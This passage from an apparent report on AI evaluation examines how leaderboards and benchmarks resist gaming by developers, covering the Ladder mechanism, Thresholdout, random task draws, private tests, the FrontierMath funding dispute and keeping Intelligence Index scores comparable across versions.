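Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Their method uses error rates, so lower is better, and η is the smallest improvement that counts:

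1. The organiser starts without a best score.
2. For each submission, the organiser calculates the error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If this is lower than the published best by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best again.

With η set to one percentage point, a run might go like this:

| Submission | Error on hidden labels | Must be below | Published score |
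|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | no limit | 30% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 28% | 29% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 28% | 29% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 28% | 27% |

The competitor cannot tell that the fourth submission was a setback and the fifth a small improvement, and the attack with random labels depends on this information.

The mechanism guarantees that, with high probability, the published score is within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error rate among all submissions so far. The true error rate is the rate over all cases of the kind the test samples. The guarantee holds even if the competitor uses every earlier score to design the next submission. The proof relies on the published score falling at most about 1/η times. This limits the number of histories a competitor can see, so the hidden labels can accurately score every submission those histories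 might lead to.

Because k appears only inside a logarithm, a competitor gains little by submitting more often. On an ordinary leaderboard, ten times as many submissions can roughly triple the false gain. But the guarantee is loose. With 4,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of η, the theorem shows only that the gap is below about 22 percentage points with 95% probability. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n). That limit is lower than the theorem's guarantee, so a better method or proof may be possible.

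The practical case for the Ladder therefore rests more on experiments. These used a version that automatically sets the required improvement at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the previous best, and n is the number of test cases. If two submissions differ in correctness on 10% of 4,000 cases, the new one has to score about half a percentage point higher. Even when Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to this version, the false gain was no larger than luck would produce among the same number of random submissions.

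They also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Sixth and eighth place swapped in the final ranking, but the rest of the top ten stayed the same. The Ladder did almost no harm to honest competitors, but the experiment could not show much benefit because the original public scores were hardly inflated. The teams averaged only about nine submissions each, so limits on submissions may be enough when competitors behave normally.

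Someone with several accounts can get around both defences. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of one for each competitor, which works with any number of accounts.

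### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout, a related method presented in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), protects held-out data while developers are still building a model. It compares the model's result on the training data with its result on the held-out data. If the difference is below a randomized threshold, it returns the training result, which the developer could have calculated anyway. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. Thresholdout stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy results.

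For example, suppose the threshold is about 2 points. If a model scores 80% on the training data and 79.6% on the held-out data, the developer sees 80%. If it scores 90% and 80%, the developer sees a score near 80% and can tell that the model has overfitted. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad ideas this approach can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

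Both methods prevent developers from working out hidden answers from scores, but a developer can still notice that a benchmark contains only coding tasks and neglect everything else.

### Why a random draw rewards breadth

Truong and colleagues study this second problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. F is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and μ(f) is the importance of task f, such as its share of real use. A model's value to society is its average score over all tasks, weighted by μ. The evaluator and the developer each know some of the tasks in F, and the developer often knows tasks from private tests that the evaluator has never seen. Some tasks may be unknown to both. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, then the developer chooses a model, and finally the evaluator runs the test.

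If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, nothing outside the list can affect the score. The paper proves that for any such list, there is a possible set of tasks and weights for which the highest-scoring model is not the best for society. A fixed test may still work if its list happens to represent real use well.

If the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer has to guess what might come up. Its best strategy is to maximise the average score weighted by π̃(f), the probability it gives to each task. As an illustration, suppose that coding and translation are equally important, that a developer has 100 days to divide between them, and that its score on each is ten times the square root of the days spent:

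| What the developer expects | Days on coding and translation | Scores | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published coding test | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 50 |
| A random task, 80% likely to be coding | 94 and 6 | 97 and 24 | 61 |
| A random task, equally likely to be either | 50 and 50 | 71 and 71 | 71 |

In this example, the random draw encourages the developer to improve translation as long as the developer thinks it might be tested, even if the evaluator has no translation test. The method's main attraction is that it can reward abilities the evaluator does not know how to test. This is also a weakness, because the incentive then depends on a mistaken belief that the developer may later correct.

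### How much the bound says

The paper limits society's loss, which is the difference between the best possible value and the value of the model the developer chooses:

loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π̃)

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum over all tasks of the absolute difference between μ and π̃. It is 0 when the developer's expectations match real use exactly, and 1 when the two do not overlap at all.

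Value is a weighted average of task scores, so no loss can exceed B. The bound therefore provides no information once TV reaches 1/4. In the second row of the example, TV is 0.3 and B is 100 points, so the formula gives a bound of 120 points, although the loss cannot exceed 100 and is actually about 10.

A more careful calculation halves the bound. The loss is at most the sum over tasks of (μ − π̃) times the difference between the best model's score and the chosen model's score. Since each difference lies between −B and B, the sum cannot exceed 2B × TV. The new bound is informative until TV reaches 1/2, but it still allows a loss of 60 points in the example. It supports the conclusion that better-informed expectations limit the possible loss, but it isn't a useful estimate of the loss on a particular benchmark.

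### What repeated rounds reveal

A score from one task is too noisy for a leaderboard. Suppose a model's scores on 400 tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points. The evaluator's estimate has a standard error of 30 points if it is based on one randomly drawn task, and 2.6 points if it is based on 100 drawn without replacement. But with the larger draw, the developer sees more of the evaluator's tasks each time and can learn which kinds the evaluator prefers.

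If the evaluator draws k tasks in each round, the developer has seen m = kt of them after t rounds. The bound then becomes:

loss ≤ 4Bm / (m + |F|)

Here |F| is the number of tasks in F. The theorem assumes that the developer knows all of them, that its initial expectations match real use, and that the proof can give those expectations as much weight as |F| observed tasks. The bound reaches B, and stops being informative, when m = |F|/3. With 400 tasks in F, this happens in round 134 if the evaluator draws one task per round, in round 17 if it draws 8, and in round 5 if it draws 32. If it draws 100, the precise leaderboard loses its guarantee in the second round.

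Truong and colleagues interpret the bound's rise towards 4B as the developer becoming able to specialise fully. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't prove it, because an upper limit can rise without the loss itself rising. With the tighter constant of 2B, the guarantee lasts until the developer has seen |F| tasks, three times as many as with 4B.

### Correcting the test between rounds

The paper's remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding and filling gaps in its test. In each round of the model, the evaluator discovers an under-tested kind of task, and larger gaps are more likely to be discovered. It then replaces a share ρ of its test with similar tasks. Evaluators could find gaps by reviewing users' reports of failures, auditing the languages and abilities a test covers, or checking whether rankings change between different parts of the test.

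With this correction, the limit on the expected loss is the smaller of two quantities:

- m / (m + |F|), which depends on how much the developer has learned
- (1 − ρ)ᵗ × √(D₀/2) + ε, which depends on how well the evaluator has corrected the test

D₀ measures how far the evaluator's original mix of tasks is from real use, and ε is the error that remains because each correction is imperfect. Old tasks also predict the next test less well over time, so m levels off at about k/ρ. The formula leaves out the earlier factor of 4B, so it is a better guide to how the loss changes over time than to its size.

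Truong and colleagues tested the theory with simulated developers and tasks based on MMLU-Pro. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions. The evaluator knew only four of these skills, which left it with 90 tasks from a pool of 400. Each developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the skills. In a single round, publishing more of the 90 tasks did not get developers to work on the other four skills. With a random draw of tasks, developers who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result.

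The researchers then simulated 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator replaced 10% or 20% of the test each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss ranged from below 0.1 to above 7.8, depending on k and ρ, and was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly. Even a total of 7.8 averages only about 0.04 per round. In the setting used to check the theorem, ε alone was about 0.4, so the formula greatly overstated the likely loss here too.

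The paper also offers a formula for the number of tasks to draw per round, balancing noise against leakage. The formula gives about 10 tasks at ρ = 0.01 and 12 at ρ = 0.1, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34, respectively. The researchers still consider the formula usable, partly because at ρ = 0.1 the total penalty was similar over a wide range of task numbers. Only the task pool came from real data, so the experiment shows that the theory is coherent but not how actual developers respond to secret tests.

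Correction may also be slow. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, although researchers produced hundreds each year.

### What evaluators keep private

Evaluators can hide the questions, the answers or the type of task. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that private test material would make up 40% of its Intelligence Index, double the previous share, to prevent gaming. The private material included all the questions in some benchmarks but only the answers in CritPt. The November version also uses 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, which brings the private share to at least 45%.

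Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* describes a benchmark that hides the type of task. A program generated 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the best move in each. Epoch AI does not reveal the game, so developers cannot easily prepare for it. Hiding the type of task addresses the problem in the evaluation game more directly than hiding individual questions from a familiar category.

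All three methods are weaker when a developer hosts its own model and can record the questions. An evaluator can ask the developer not to keep them, but usually cannot check whether it has complied. Testing the model on the evaluator's own computers avoids this problem, though few developers of proprietary models are likely to hand over their weights.

### Monthly renewal

If an evaluator replaces its questions regularly, leaked ones soon lose their value. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month using recent information. Truong and colleagues expect this approach to work in the short term but to have limits if the new questions keep coming from the same distribution. In that case, a developer can train for next month's test without seeing its questions.

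In the experiments on reworded test questions described earlier, training on half of a benchmark also raised scores on the other half, which supports this concern. Replacing the questions every month is therefore a good defence against memorised answers, but an evaluator also has to change the kinds of task to discourage narrow training.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A developer that pays for a secret test may also gain access to its contents. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, and soon reported a record score on it for its model o3. After the arrangement caused controversy, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions of all but a planned set of 50, for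 which it would receive only the statements.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not the details of ownership and access. Epoch AI admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know an AI company was paying for the work, and that its contract had not stopped it from telling them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their problems.

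OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew attention to the arrangement, urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. This does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, but when o3 set its record, Epoch AI was still preparing the 50 problems it would use to test models without OpenAI having received the solutions.

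Later results allow a limited check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on the rest. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems:

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out from OpenAI | Score with access | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 20 | 25% | 55% |

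Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. In an earlier test of GPT-5 Pro, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems the model solved were among the 20 held out. These results give no sign that OpenAI's models benefited from access to the solutions, but the samples are small. In Tiers 1–3, only an advantage of about 15 points or more would stand out clearly from chance.

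The comparison for Tiers 1–3 also tests only access to solutions, because OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems. A developer in that position could have mathematicians or a strong model solve the 53 problems whose solutions it lacks. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are safer because OpenAI has neither their statements nor their solutions. Because only OpenAI has this access, other developers have reason to distrust a comparison with its models, even if it never misuses the problems. An evaluator could avoid much of this distrust by accepting money only on terms that keep the test from the funder, and by disclosing those terms before anyone contributes questions.

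### Checking a test that outsiders cannot see

Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. Researchers could examine faulty tests in SWE-bench because the tasks were public. With FrontierMath, the public depends largely on Epoch AI to find and report errors. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records problems with two Tier 4 questions in January 2026. Epoch AI's FrontierMath results also differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch AI could only suggest reasons, such as OpenAI using more computing, a better harness or a different subset of problems. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the problems.

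Evaluators can reduce this disadvantage without revealing the live test. Artificial Analysis publishes its grading prompts and a sample data set for AA-Briefcase, while keeping the main test private. An independent auditor could inspect the hidden questions under a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test in advance, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. If the evaluator released the questions after retiring them, outsiders could confirm that these were the questions used and look for errors. The public would have to wait to examine the test, and the released questions would give developers practice material for similar tests.

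### Keeping scores comparable

Random draws and new questions also make scores harder to compare. Within a round, an evaluator can reduce the noise in comparisons between models by giving them all the same draw. If the models find the same tasks difficult, much of the noise cancels out in the difference between their scores. This doesn't help with comparing scores from different rounds, because the tasks change.

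The Intelligence Index shows how quickly an evaluator may need to change a test. Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. By October, the company had dropped, revised or replaced all nine benchmarks in the version it introduced in June. When version 4.0 arrived in January, the highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder, even though the models had not become worse.

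Subtracting a constant would not make the versions comparable. The scores below come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June, and from the launch of version 4.1 on 16 June by Artificial Analysis (2026):

| Model | 7 June | 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |
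| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |

The models' settings may differ slightly between the two lists, but the changes are too uneven to be just a shift in difficulty. The new version gave more weight to agent tasks, so it measured a somewhat different mix of abilities. When Artificial Analysis (2026) made smaller changes in August, replacing several graders and updating one benchmark, most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

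Artificial Analysis recalculated its published scores after the August update, which is the most direct way to keep a ranking consistent. Recalculating requires running old models again, which is expensive when the tasks change and impossible once a developer withdraws a model. Evaluators who cannot rerun every model can publish the old and new scores side by side for the models tested on both versions.

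A frozen reference scale solves the narrower problem of keeping old totals stable. AA-Briefcase ratings come from comparisons between models, so they can shift whenever a new model joins. When Artificial Analysis adds a model, it therefore freezes the rating used in the index, and it fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at 1,000. Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that the rating shown on the benchmark's own page can still change, so someone who recalculates the index from current ratings may get a different total. Two models' frozen ratings may also come from different dates and be based on different opponents.

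Reference scales can change within months. GDPval-AA, another benchmark with ratings of this kind, set human experts at 1,000 in June 2026. By October, Artificial Analysis had switched to a scale that set a DeepSeek model at 1,600, and had then removed the benchmark from the index.

Ho and colleagues' statistical linking, described earlier, lets evaluators change tests more freely, because a new test can be added to the scale if enough models have scores on both it and older tests. Artificial Analysis now publishes a Progress Index based on a similar method. Linking assumes that the old and new tests measure much the same ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions this assumption for comparisons between people and AI, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for models. It estimates four abilities instead of one.

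Linking also conflicts with the purpose of changing a test. An evaluator needs some shared tasks to connect the versions, but developers may have trained their models for those tasks. If the models' scores improve only on the shared tasks, the new tasks will look harder than they are, and the linked scale will overstate progress. The evaluator can keep the shared tasks private, use each one for only a few versions, and check whether models improve on them more than on fresh tasks of the same kind.
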